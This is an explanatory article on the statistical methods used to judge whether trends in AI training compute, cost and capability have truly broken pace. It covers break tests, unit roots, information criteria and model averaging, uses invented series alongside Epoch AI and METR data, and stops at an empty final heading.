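# Testing whether AI compute, cost and capability trends have really changed pace

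## What is a break in a trend, and why does the answer depend on the assumed curve?

A trend break is a lasting change, at some date, in the level or growth rate of a series. The disputed series in artificial intelligence (AI) measure the computation used to train models, the cost of training them, and their capabilities. Observers regularly report that one of these series has changed pace. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic's scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

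A claim that a trend has broken compares what happened with what would have happened if the old trend had continued. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so an analyst has to assume the trend follows some type of curve, called a functional form, and extend that curve. A series that bends upward has broken from its trend if the assumed form is a straight line, but the same data may contain no break if the assumed form is a curve that gradually steepens.

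### The four series

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* treats a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the compute needed to qualify rises as models grow. Training cost is the money spent on a training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that this cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. That figure covers energy and a share of the hardware's price, for the final training run only.

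The other two series measure capability. A single benchmark is a poor ruler for this, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty, a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, compare to the Elo ratings of chess players. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

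expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities near D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

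METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is how long human experts take. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

For both capability measures, analysts mostly work with the frontier series, which keeps only the models that beat every earlier one.

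### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Compute, cost and time horizon grow by multiplication, so on an ordinary chart the last few points sit far above the rest, which look almost flat. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios span equal distances, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on this scale, and the slope is its growth rate.

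Doubling time expresses the same slope in months. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it doubles every 12 / log₂(g) months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. The choice of unit affects how large a change sounds. When a doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, annual growth goes from 3.3 times to 8 times, but the line on a logarithmic chart becomes only 1.75 times as steep. The slope after a breakpoint divided by the slope before it, here 1.75, is called the slope ratio, and it is the fairest way to compare claims about different series.

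The ECI doesn't need a logarithm because its points already behave roughly like logarithmic units. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Since the scale is arbitrary, a slope of 14 points a year is meaningful only when compared with another slope, such as an earlier one of 6 points a year.

From here on, y stands for the logarithm of a series (or for the ECI itself) and t for time in years.

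### Jumps, bends and curves

A series can depart from a straight line in at least three ways. In a level shift, y jumps once and then keeps rising at the old rate. In a change of slope, y doesn't jump but rises at a new rate after some date. In smooth curvature, the growth rate changes continuously, so no single date marks the change. Upward curvature on a logarithmic scale is superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

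The ECI frontier shows how large a level shift can be. In early September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-mini, which scores 136.6. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year, so the record rose in one day by more than a year's progress at that rate. Reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year, so the slope changed as well as the level.

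Confusing a one-time jump with a change in growth rate leads to wrong forecasts. Suppose a series gains one doubling a year for six years, plus a single extra doubling at year three. Its underlying growth rate stays at one doubling a year, but the straight line that fits it with the smallest squared error has a slope of 1.25. By year nine, that line reaches 11 doublings, while the series reaches only 10. The same ambiguity affects the estimate for Anthropic, which rests on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, and a slope ratio of 1.63 then matched the data quite well.

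### Six functional forms

The table lists the curves that recur in these disputes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted the first five, among others, to four capability measures.

| Form | Formula for y | What it implies about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | The doubling time stays the same indefinitely |
| Piecewise linear | a + bt + d·max(0, t − T) | Growth changes from b to b + d at date T, then holds steady |
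| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | With c above zero, growth rises by the same amount, 2c, every year |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | y becomes infinite at date t₀ |
| Logistic | L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Growth slows after date m and y levels off at L |

The word "exponential" can be confusing here because it can describe either the time horizon or its logarithm. When METR reports that the time horizon grows exponentially, it means that the number of hours grows exponentially, so its logarithm follows a straight line (the first row). If the logarithm itself grew exponentially, the number of hours would grow doubly exponentially, which is far faster.

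Hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a finite date, while doubly exponential growth stays finite at every date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes hyperbolic growth to a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, so that the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that other curves can also become infinite at a finite date. If capability A grows at the rate A·log(A), the result is doubly exponential and stays finite. If it grows at the rate e^A, it lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment but still becomes infinite at a finite date. Early data from such a process would give little warning of that outcome.

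The logistic curve raises the opposite difficulty, since its early part looks just like an exponential. METR calls it a poor fit to the time horizon because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and warns that with only the early part of the curve to fit, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR's own S-curve had its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, far in the future. The paper fits another S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, using the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at that point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been under about five hours.

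The plateau predicted by Ge and colleagues' S-curve did not occur. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described capabilities as still climbing fast and getting harder to measure. Yet the S-curve had fitted past data closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, because METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The S-curve forecast proved fragile too, although Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts and were not offering a rigorous one of their own.

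### A smooth curve that passes for a break

An invented series shows how easily curvature turns into a "break". Let y, in doublings, follow

y = t + 0.1t²

for six years. Growth starts at 1 doubling a year and rises smoothly to 2.2. Nothing happens at any particular date.

Fitted by least squares, the best single line is y = 1.6t − 0.6, and the best two-piece line bends at year three, with a slope of 1.3 before the bend and 1.9 after it.

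| Year | True curve | Single line | Two-piece line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.65 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.55 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 9.45 |
| 9 (extrapolated) | 17.1 | 13.8 | 15.15 |

The single line misses by up to 0.6 doublings, running too low at both ends and too high in the middle. The two-piece line never misses by more than 0.15 doublings. Real measurements are much less precise than that. GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, has an ECI of 161.7 with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. At 5 points to a doubling, that is an uncertainty of about 0.6 doublings either way, four times the two-piece line's largest error.

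An analyst who compares only these two candidates will therefore prefer the two-piece line, and any reasonable test statistic will support that choice. The analyst will report that progress accelerated by 46% in year three (1.9 divided by 1.3), and others will then look for a cause in that year.

The observation window determines the date of the bend. With eight years of data from the same curve, the best-fitting bend moves to year four, and the slopes before and after it become 1.4 and 2.2. The estimated date of a real break should stay roughly the same as new data arrive.

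An analyst can also mistake a real break for a smooth curve. Suppose a series bends at year three, when its slope rises from 1.3 to 1.9 doublings a year. A quadratic fitted to it misses by at most 0.17 doublings over the six years, again well within ordinary noise, so an analyst who had considered only smooth curves would report steady acceleration. Extended to year nine, the quadratic reaches 16.9 doublings, while the series reaches 15.15.

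Rejecting a straight line shows only that the trend is not straight. It could still have a jump or a bend, or follow any kind of curve. To show a break, an analyst has to show that a bend or jump beats the smooth alternatives, which is much harder than rejecting a straight line when there are only a few dozen noisy points. On three of Epoch AI's four measures, a single line did poorly and the best performer was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. Ho and colleagues likewise caution that their method for detecting a speed-up assumes a single breakpoint, when real accelerations may be more continuous.

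### What the choice of curve changes

The choice of curve hardly matters over the period the data cover. But by year nine of the invented series, the single line and the true curve are 3.3 doublings apart, which is nearly a factor of ten in the underlying quantity. The two-piece line is closer, though still too low by a factor of almost four.

Forecasts from METR's data diverge in the same way. A 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the results for models up to GPT-5.2 and found that all four matched the past about equally well. On average, the straight line reached a one-month time horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the averages were July 2032 and December 2029. Another of the four shapes, which has a ceiling, almost never reached either mark. The reanalysis also tried a curve that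 becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data did not narrow down that date, and the estimate stayed where the initial assumptions had put it. In a note on the limitations of its measure, METR (2026) says that the results of the AI Futures timelines model, a prominent forecast of when AI will reach various milestones, depend heavily on exactly how superexponential the growth of the time horizon will be, and that there is little data on this.

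The choice of curve can also affect company safety commitments. Anthropic has tied one of its thresholds to AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In the invented series, growth passes twice its starting rate at year five, but the two-piece line fitted to the same six years has a slope ratio of 1.46, so an analyst relying on it would report no doubling.

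## How do formal break tests work, and when do they mislead?

A formal break test fits two trends to the same data, one with a break and one without, and checks whether the break improves the fit by more than chance would. The trend without a break is the null hypothesis, which in the standard tests is a single straight line.

As a test case, we can measure the invented smooth curve, y = t + 0.1t², in the middle of every quarter for six years, which gives 24 points. We then give each point an error of 0.2 doublings, with signs repeating in the order + − − + − + + −. With this order, the errors don't change the slope of a line fitted to the whole sample or to either half.

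### A date fixed in advance

Chow's test, published in 1960, suits a date that the analyst picks before looking at the data. Its null hypothesis, as SAS's *Chow Tests* puts it, is that the same coefficients hold in both parts of the sample. For a straight-line trend the steps are:

1. Fit one line to all n points and add up the squared residuals. Call the total S₀.
2. Fit separate lines before and after the date and add up the squared residuals from both. Call this total S₁.
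3. Compute F = [(S₀ − S₁)/2] / [S₁/(n − 4)].

The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, and n − 4 is the number of points minus the four fitted coefficients (two intercepts and two slopes). S₁ can never exceed S₀, because both lines can match the single line, so the test depends on how much smaller S₁ is.

With the break date set at year three, the invented series gives S₀ = 2.67, S₁ = 1.06 and F = 15.1. If the trend were straight and the errors independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 3.49 only 5% of the time. The test therefore strongly rejects a straight line, which is correct because the trend isn't straight.

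### A date found by searching

In disputes about AI trends, analysts usually choose the break date by looking at the chart. An analyst who notices a bend in late 2025 and then runs Chow's test at December 2025 has already searched for the date by eye. Also in 1960, Quandt proposed making this search explicit by computing the statistic at every candidate date, except those too close to either end of the data, and keeping the largest value, now called sup-F.

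The largest value needs a higher cutoff because the test searches many dates, and even around a perfectly straight trend, random errors make some date look like a bend. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the distribution of this largest value. Standard distribution theory doesn't apply because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break.

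Andrews's 2003 correction to that paper gives cutoffs from 100,000 simulations. When two coefficients may change, the 5% cutoff is 5.97 for a single date, 11.72 for a search over the middle 70% of the sample, and 12.80 for a search over the middle 90%. The test statistic is about twice F, so the first two cutoffs correspond to F values of roughly 3.0 and 5.9. In series with no break, a search over the middle 70% gives a statistic above 10.00 one time in ten, so an analyst who searches but keeps the single-date cutoff of 5.97 will find false breaks in much more than 10% of such series.

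In the invented series, the search finds its highest F, 16.3, at two and a quarter years. The curve alone would put the break at year three, the midpoint, but the small, balanced errors moved it nine months earlier.

Another limitation of the table for growth data is that it assumes any stretch of the sample carries information about the coefficients in proportion to its length. This is reasonable for a regressor that fluctuates around a stable average. When the regressor is time, which rises steadily, information about the slope grows with the cube of the length, so half the years carry only an eighth of it. The largest F then follows a different distribution from the one behind the table. Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, extended the theory to trending regressors, but analysts still need cutoffs that suit their own model and sample size.

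*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a recent benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, shows how much this can matter. Its compute multiplier is the computation an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by what the model needs. Its performance multiplier compares final scores regardless of computation. Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break in each multiplier across 17 frontier models, leaving at least three models on either side. They obtained their cutoffs by rerunning the search on 3,000 artificial series with no break.

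For the compute multiplier, sup-F was 26.5 (p < 0.001). The break fell at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and the doubling time dropped from 14.0 months to 3.0. For the performance multiplier, sup-F was 7.2, which is significant at the 5% level by Andrews's table (cutoff about 5.9). But the simulations gave p = 0.12, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend.

### A correct rejection, wrongly read

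The rejection in the invented series did not arise by chance, and more data would strengthen it. When a straight line is fitted to a parabola, the average squared gap between them grows with the fourth power of the window's length. Fitting a separate line to each half of the window therefore removes 15/16 of the average squared gap, however gentle the curve. Only measurement error keeps F down. With monthly instead of quarterly points and errors of the same size, F at year three rises from 15 to about 52.

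Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proved a general version of this. Let ρ be the share of the squared residuals that the break removes, ρ = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀. Then

F = [(n − 4)/2] × ρ/(1 − ρ)

If the true trend is a line, ρ shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. If the trend is a smooth curve such as t log t, or any power of t above one, ρ stays above a fixed positive level at every candidate date, and F grows without limit. A break test will eventually reject the hypothesis of no break for every such curve, and it will always return a break date.

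Climate researchers have disagreed about whether warming has sped up, much as AI researchers now disagree about AI trends. One group found no detectable surge in warming in data up to 2023, while another reported acceleration with over 98% confidence using data up to 2024. Vera-Valdés concludes that the breaks reported in the temperature record could all be part of one continuous curve. The same could be true of the breakpoint that Ho and colleagues place in April 2024, where their slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 a year.

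### Several breaks, and running totals

*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the search to series that may break more than once. For each number of breaks, the method finds the dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals. It then tests no break against one, one against two, and so on, stopping when an extra break no longer improves the fit significantly. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) recommends testing each step at the 1% level when allowing up to five breaks, which keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%.

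The sequence can stop too early. If growth speeds up and later returns to its old rate, a single break may barely improve the fit even though two would improve it greatly. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which tests the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of any number up to a limit. They also note that in most regressions with several breaks, a search for just one will converge on one of the true dates as data accumulate, but it may not when the breaks are in a linear trend.

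The method also finds false breaks in smooth curves. Each half of a parabola is also curved, so with enough data the method will split the halves too, reporting two breaks, then three. Short AI series have too little data. Practitioners usually require each segment to hold at least 15% of the sample, but for 15 models that is only two points, which a line always fits exactly.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, doesn't need a candidate break date. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, adds up the residuals in time order, and measures how far the running total gets from zero. The test statistic is the largest distance from zero divided by σ√n, where σ is the typical size of a residual and n is the number of data points. For the invented series, the statistic is 0.93, below the usual 5% cutoff of 1.36, so CUSUM doesn't detect the break that the other tests found easily.

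Part of the reason is that the single line fits badly, which inflates σ from 0.2 to 0.35. Casini and Perron warn that in tests of this kind a larger change can make detection less likely. The cutoff of 1.36 is also too strict, because it is meant for series without a trend, and fitting a slope as well as a level halves the spread of the running total in the middle of the sample. *Partial Sum Processes of Residual-Based and Wald-type Break-Point Statistics in Time Series* (2022) shows that the search statistics amount to a reweighted CUSUM, and that they have more power because they use residuals from the model with the break.

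### Lines that meet and lines that don't

Segmented regression fits separate straight lines to successive parts of a series. Chow's test lets the two lines have different intercepts, so the series can jump at the break as well as change slope. In the piecewise linear form from the table of curves, the lines must meet, which rules out a jump and leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate. If growth did change without a jump, this makes the estimates more precise. It also simplifies confidence intervals for the break date. *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System* (2018) describes joined trends as a rare case in which the estimated break date follows a normal distribution in large samples, so ordinary confidence intervals apply.

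If the series did jump, forcing the lines to meet gives misleading results. For example, if the earlier series has a single extra doubling at year three, separate lines recover it exactly, but joined lines have two equally good best fits. Growth slows from 1.3 to 1.0 doublings a year at year 4.5 in one, and speeds up from 1.0 to 1.3 at year 1.5 in the other. Although neither change happened, an analyst could report a slowdown or a speed-up from the same data.

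Fitting both versions is therefore worthwhile. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced their separate lines with lines that meet at the break, the median doubling time after the break fell only from 2.7 to 2.5 months, so the fast recent growth they found doesn't come from mistaking a one-time jump for a steeper trend.

### AIC, BIC and the price of a breakpoint

Chow's F compares a line with two lines. To compare two lines with a quadratic, neither of which contains the other, analysts often turn to information criteria. For least-squares fits with normal errors, and leaving out constants that all the models share,

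AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n)

where S is the sum of squared residuals and k the number of parameters. Lower is better. BIC charges more per parameter once n reaches 8.

It is hard to decide what k should be for a model with a break, because the analyst found the break date by trying many values, so it isn't an ordinary coefficient. Some analysts leave it out of k and others count it once. Boldea and Hall report work that found the right penalty for a break date to be three times the penalty for a coefficient, under assumptions that include fairly small breaks.

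On short series, the number of parameters counted for the break date can decide the result. With 15 points and no parameter counted for the date, two joined lines have a lower BIC than a single line if they cut the sum of squared residuals by at least 17%. The threshold rises to 30% if the date counts as one parameter and to 51% if it counts as three.

Here is how the candidates do on the 24 points of the invented series, with the date counted once.

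| Model | S | k | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2.67 | 2 | −48.7 | −46.3 |
| Two lines that meet | 1.03 | 4 | −67.5 | −62.8 |
| Two separate lines | 1.02 | 5 | −65.9 | −60.0 |
| Quadratic | 0.96 | 3 | −71.3 | −67.7 |

The quadratic scores best on both criteria, and would even if the break date were free. If the analyst had left the quadratic out, both criteria would have favored a break by a wide margin. But the quadratic scores only slightly better than the joined lines, and less regular errors could reverse their order.

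A clearly better BIC also doesn't show which model's forecast is right. In the temperature data, BIC favoured a quadratic trend over a t log t trend by 8 to 22 points in all five datasets, but Vera-Valdés found that the 95% bands of the two projections overlapped through 2050.

### Random walks that look like broken trends

So far the errors have been temporary, with each measurement scattering around a fixed trend. In a random walk with drift, the errors last:

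yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ

A random walk with drift rises by b per step on average, but an unusually large step also raises every later value. Econometricians say such a series has a unit root, because the coefficient on the previous value is exactly one. The series moves away from any straight line for long stretches, and those stretches look like breaks.

A Chow test can easily find a break in a random walk that has none. The typical squared distance of a random walk from its best-fitting line is proportional to the length of the stretch, so fitting a separate line to each half of the series cuts the sum of squared residuals by about half. With 24 points, that gives an F of roughly 10, against a single-date cutoff of 3.49, and F keeps growing as the series gets longer.

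A trend with a break in it can also be mistaken for a random walk. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that if a series fluctuates around such a trend, standard tests can't reject a random walk, however much data there is. When he allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash in a set of long American economic series, and for a change of slope after the 1973 oil price shock in postwar output, he could reject the random walk with high confidence for most of the series. On his account, only those two events had lasting effects, and everything else was fluctuation around a trend.

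In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected that Perron had treated the break dates 1929 and 1973 as known in advance, when he could hardly have chosen them without knowing the data. Their test searches for the date most favourable to a broken trend and compares the result with a stricter cutoff.

The Zivot-Andrews test can also mislead, because its null hypothesis is a random walk with no break. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2014), in *On infimum Dickey–Fuller unit root tests*, examined tests of this type on random walks whose drift changes. If the change comes in the first two-thirds of the sample, the probability that the tests wrongly reject the random walk approaches one as the sample grows. An analyst would then report a stable trend with one break when the series is a random walk.

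Two later methods test directly for a break in trend, which is what matters when asking whether AI progress changed pace, and aim to work whether the errors are temporary or follow a random walk. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009), in *Simple, Robust, and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis*, compute one statistic from the series itself, which suits temporary errors, and another from the changes between consecutive observations, which suits a random walk. They then take a weighted average of the two.

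Perron and Yabu's method, in *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component*, first estimates how much of each error carries over to the next observation. If the estimate is within 1/√n of one, where n is the number of observations, the method sets it to exactly one, and then adjusts the data before testing. Casini and Perron judge it the more powerful of the two overall. With 16 models, however, the method treats any estimated carry-over above 0.75 as a random walk, and 16 observations give only a very rough estimate of the carry-over.

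### What AI data do to these tests

Econometricians built these methods for quarterly output and monthly prices, with hundreds of evenly spaced observations. AI series often have 10 to 20, mostly recent. Of the 17 models in the TasteVal trend, only six came out before GPT-5.2. The estimate of the old growth rate depends on those six, and the 95% interval for the old doubling time runs from 6.6 to 54 months.

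The uneven spacing of releases is itself a problem. In the same data, 11 months separate the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, while 11 models are clustered in the period from GPT-5.2 onwards. Standard corrections for correlated errors assume that observations are evenly spaced in time. The search for a break also has more candidate dates where releases are dense.

Errors in AI series are rarely independent, because models from one company share data and methods, and all the models are tested on the same benchmark questions. Instead of averaging out along a line, correlated errors pull several neighbouring points in the same direction, which looks like a bend. In the temperature study, correlation raised the 5% cutoff for a curvature coefficient from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.5.

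Series that include only record-setting models add another distortion. If a model sets the record because its score came out too high by luck, later models that are truly better may fail to beat it and drop out of the data. The series then shows a jump, a gap and a slow stretch that did not occur in the underlying capabilities. The error persists until another model passes the record, much like a shock in a random walk.

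Most people want to look for breaks at the end of the sample, but trimming removes the last few dates from the search, and a break just before them depends on a handful of models. When Jaffe and Sherburn dropped their two newest models, 82% of resampled datasets had a significant break, compared with at least 91% under every other variation they tried.

Quantargo's *Univariate Andrews Test for End-of-Sample Structural Change* documents a separate test by Andrews, which checks whether the last few observations fit the trend as well as earlier stretches of equal length do. With 15 models and a suspected change in the last three, there are only ten earlier stretches, too few to estimate how poor a fit would occur by chance 5% of the time.

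The uncertainty range for the growth rate after a break should also include uncertainty about the break's date. TasteVal's break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48% of resampled datasets and on GPT-5.4 in 20%. Holding the date fixed gave a doubling time of 2.3 to 4.8 months after the break. Re-estimating the date in each resampled dataset widened that range to 1.7 to 5.0 months.

### Simulating the alternatives

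The best general remedy is to replace the printed cutoff with a simulated one. Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap for this, even where a table exists. In the version they describe, the analyst fits the model with no break, multiplies each residual by a random number such as +1 or −1, and adds the results back to the fitted trend. The analyst then repeats the entire search for a break date on the simulated series. After 400 to 1,000 rounds, the analyst knows how large sup-F gets when there is no break. Because the simulated series can keep the real release dates, uneven spacing is no longer a problem.

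Flipping signs one at a time destroys any correlation between neighbouring errors. Vera-Valdés avoided this by flipping ten consecutive months together, which is feasible with 672 months of data. But 15 models in blocks of three give only 16 distinct outcomes, because reversing every sign leaves F unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.06. Boldea and Hall add that nobody has yet proved that a block method works for their multiple-break tests, though they expect it to.

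A bootstrap from a straight line still tests only whether the trend is a straight line. Evidence for a break requires a null hypothesis that includes smooth acceleration. A direct test for acceleration adds a squared term to the line and checks whether its coefficient differs from zero. In the invented series, the coefficient is 6.1 standard errors from zero. The test detects both smooth acceleration and a sudden bend, since either would make the term significant. Harvey, Leybourne and Xiao (2009) offer a more flexible version that builds the curve from sine and cosine waves and allows for random-walk errors.

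The more demanding approach is to generate artificial series from the best smooth curve, with errors as large and as persistent as the real ones, and to keep only the records if the original series did. For each artificial series, the analyst measures how much better the best break fits than the best smooth curve. A break is credible if its margin in the real data is larger than nearly all of the simulated margins. In the invented series, the break has no such margin, because the quadratic fits better than either pair of lines and uses fewer parameters.

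Nobody has yet tested TasteVal's break against a smooth curve. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the residuals from their single line are positive at both ends of the period and negative in the middle. Slow growth followed by fast growth would produce this pattern, but so would a steadily steepening curve. They made all 3,000 of their artificial series by adding reshuffled residuals to a straight line, so the p-value below 0.001 is strong evidence against constant growth with independent errors, but it doesn't rule out a smooth curve.

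## What does averaging over several growth curves settle?

Model averaging combines forecasts from several growth curves, giving more weight to curves with more support. Most analysts instead pick one curve and treat it as if it had generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues warned in *Bayesian model averaging* that this habit produces over-confident conclusions. In the examples in *Bayesian Model Averaging*, averaging also gave better predictions of new data.

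For year nine of the invented series, the single line forecast 13.8 doublings, the two-piece line 15.15 and the quadratic 17.1. Suppose an analyst gives them weights of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The averaged forecast is

0.1 × 13.8 + 0.45 × 15.15 + 0.45 × 17.1 ≈ 15.9

An analyst can also read the same weights as probabilities about the past. Only the two-piece line contains a sudden break, so the probability of a break is 0.45. Growth speeds up under both the two-piece line and the quadratic, so the probability that it sped up is 0.9. The analyst can therefore be fairly confident that growth sped up but very unsure whether it did so suddenly.

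The 0.9 is also harder to overturn, because it depends only on the weight of the single line. If the analyst shifts weight from the two-piece line to the quadratic, leaving the first with 0.1 and the second with 0.8, the probability of a break falls to 0.1 and the forecast rises to 16.6. Swapping those two weights gives a probability of 0.8 and a forecast of 15.2. The data give little basis for choosing between these splits, since the two curves never differ by more than 0.15 doublings over the six years observed.

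An averaged forecast needs an error range that covers the disagreement between curves. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, recommend

variance = Σ wᵢ [vᵢ + (fᵢ − f̄)²]

where wᵢ is a curve's weight, fᵢ its forecast, vᵢ the variance of that forecast if the curve is right, and f̄ the average. In the example, disagreement alone gives a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.2 in the underlying quantity. The scale matters too. Averaging the quantity itself instead of its logarithm gives 16.3 doublings, which is a third higher.

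### Weights from AIC and BIC

The simplest weights come from the information criteria. If Δᵢ is the gap between a curve's AIC and the lowest AIC among the candidates, its Akaike weight is

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

Burnham and Anderson interpret this weight as the probability that, of all the candidates, curve i loses the least information about reality at the current sample size. This doesn't require any candidate to be true. Replacing AIC with BIC in the formula gives the approximate posterior probability (the probability after seeing the data) that curve i is the one that would come closest to the truth with unlimited data, or the simplest such curve if several tie. This assumes that all the candidates started out equally probable.

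For short series, Burnham and Anderson recommend a corrected score, AICc, which adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1) to AIC. K counts the error variance as well as the coefficients. They would drop the correction only when n exceeds about 40 times K, which for a straight line means 120 models. Applied to the 24 points of the invented series, with the break date counted as one parameter, the three scores give these weights:

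| Curve | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Two lines that meet | 12.3% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Two separate lines | 5.5% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Quadratic | 82.2% | 91.1% | 90.6% |

An acceleration is almost certain in all three columns. The probability of a break is the sum of the two middle rows, which is 18% with AIC and about 9% with the other two. That probability depends even more on how the analyst counts the break date. With BIC, it is 34% if the date is not counted as a parameter, 9% if it counts as one and 0.4% if it counts as three.

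Statisticians have long disagreed about which criterion should supply the weights. Burnham and Anderson show that Akaike weights are approximately posterior probabilities under a prior that multiplies a curve's initial probability by √n/e for every extra parameter, where n is the number of data points and e is about 2.72. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) objects that this strongly favours complex models, and proposes BIC weights with openly chosen priors. Burnham and Anderson had already argued that larger samples can support more parameters, and that giving every curve the same prior is "never innocent" either. The dispute is minor for AI trends because they have few data points. The factor is 1.8 per extra parameter with 24 points, compared with 12 with 1,000.

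### Bayesian model averaging

Full Bayesian model averaging computes the posterior probabilities directly. For curve Mₖ and data y,

p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the curve's prior probability and p(y | Mₖ) is its marginal likelihood:

p(y | Mₖ) = ∫ p(y | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

The integral averages the fit over every value of the parameters θ, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand. A flexible curve can follow many paths, most of which fit badly and lower its average. This penalizes flexibility without counting parameters. The averaged forecast is a mixture of the curves' forecast distributions, each weighted by its curve's posterior probability.

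However, a model's posterior probability depends strongly on the priors for its parameters. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 is already almost flat over that range. Widening it to 100 barely changes the estimate but cuts the model's posterior probability by a factor of about ten.

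The change of slope at a break is one such parameter. If a straight line and a broken one come out equally probable, making the prior on the slope change ten times wider lowers the probability of a break from 0.5 to about 0.09. A very wide prior therefore favors the straight line, even though it may look neutral. It is better to choose a range of slope changes that would be plausible for the series, and to report how the result varies with that range.

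### A distribution over break dates

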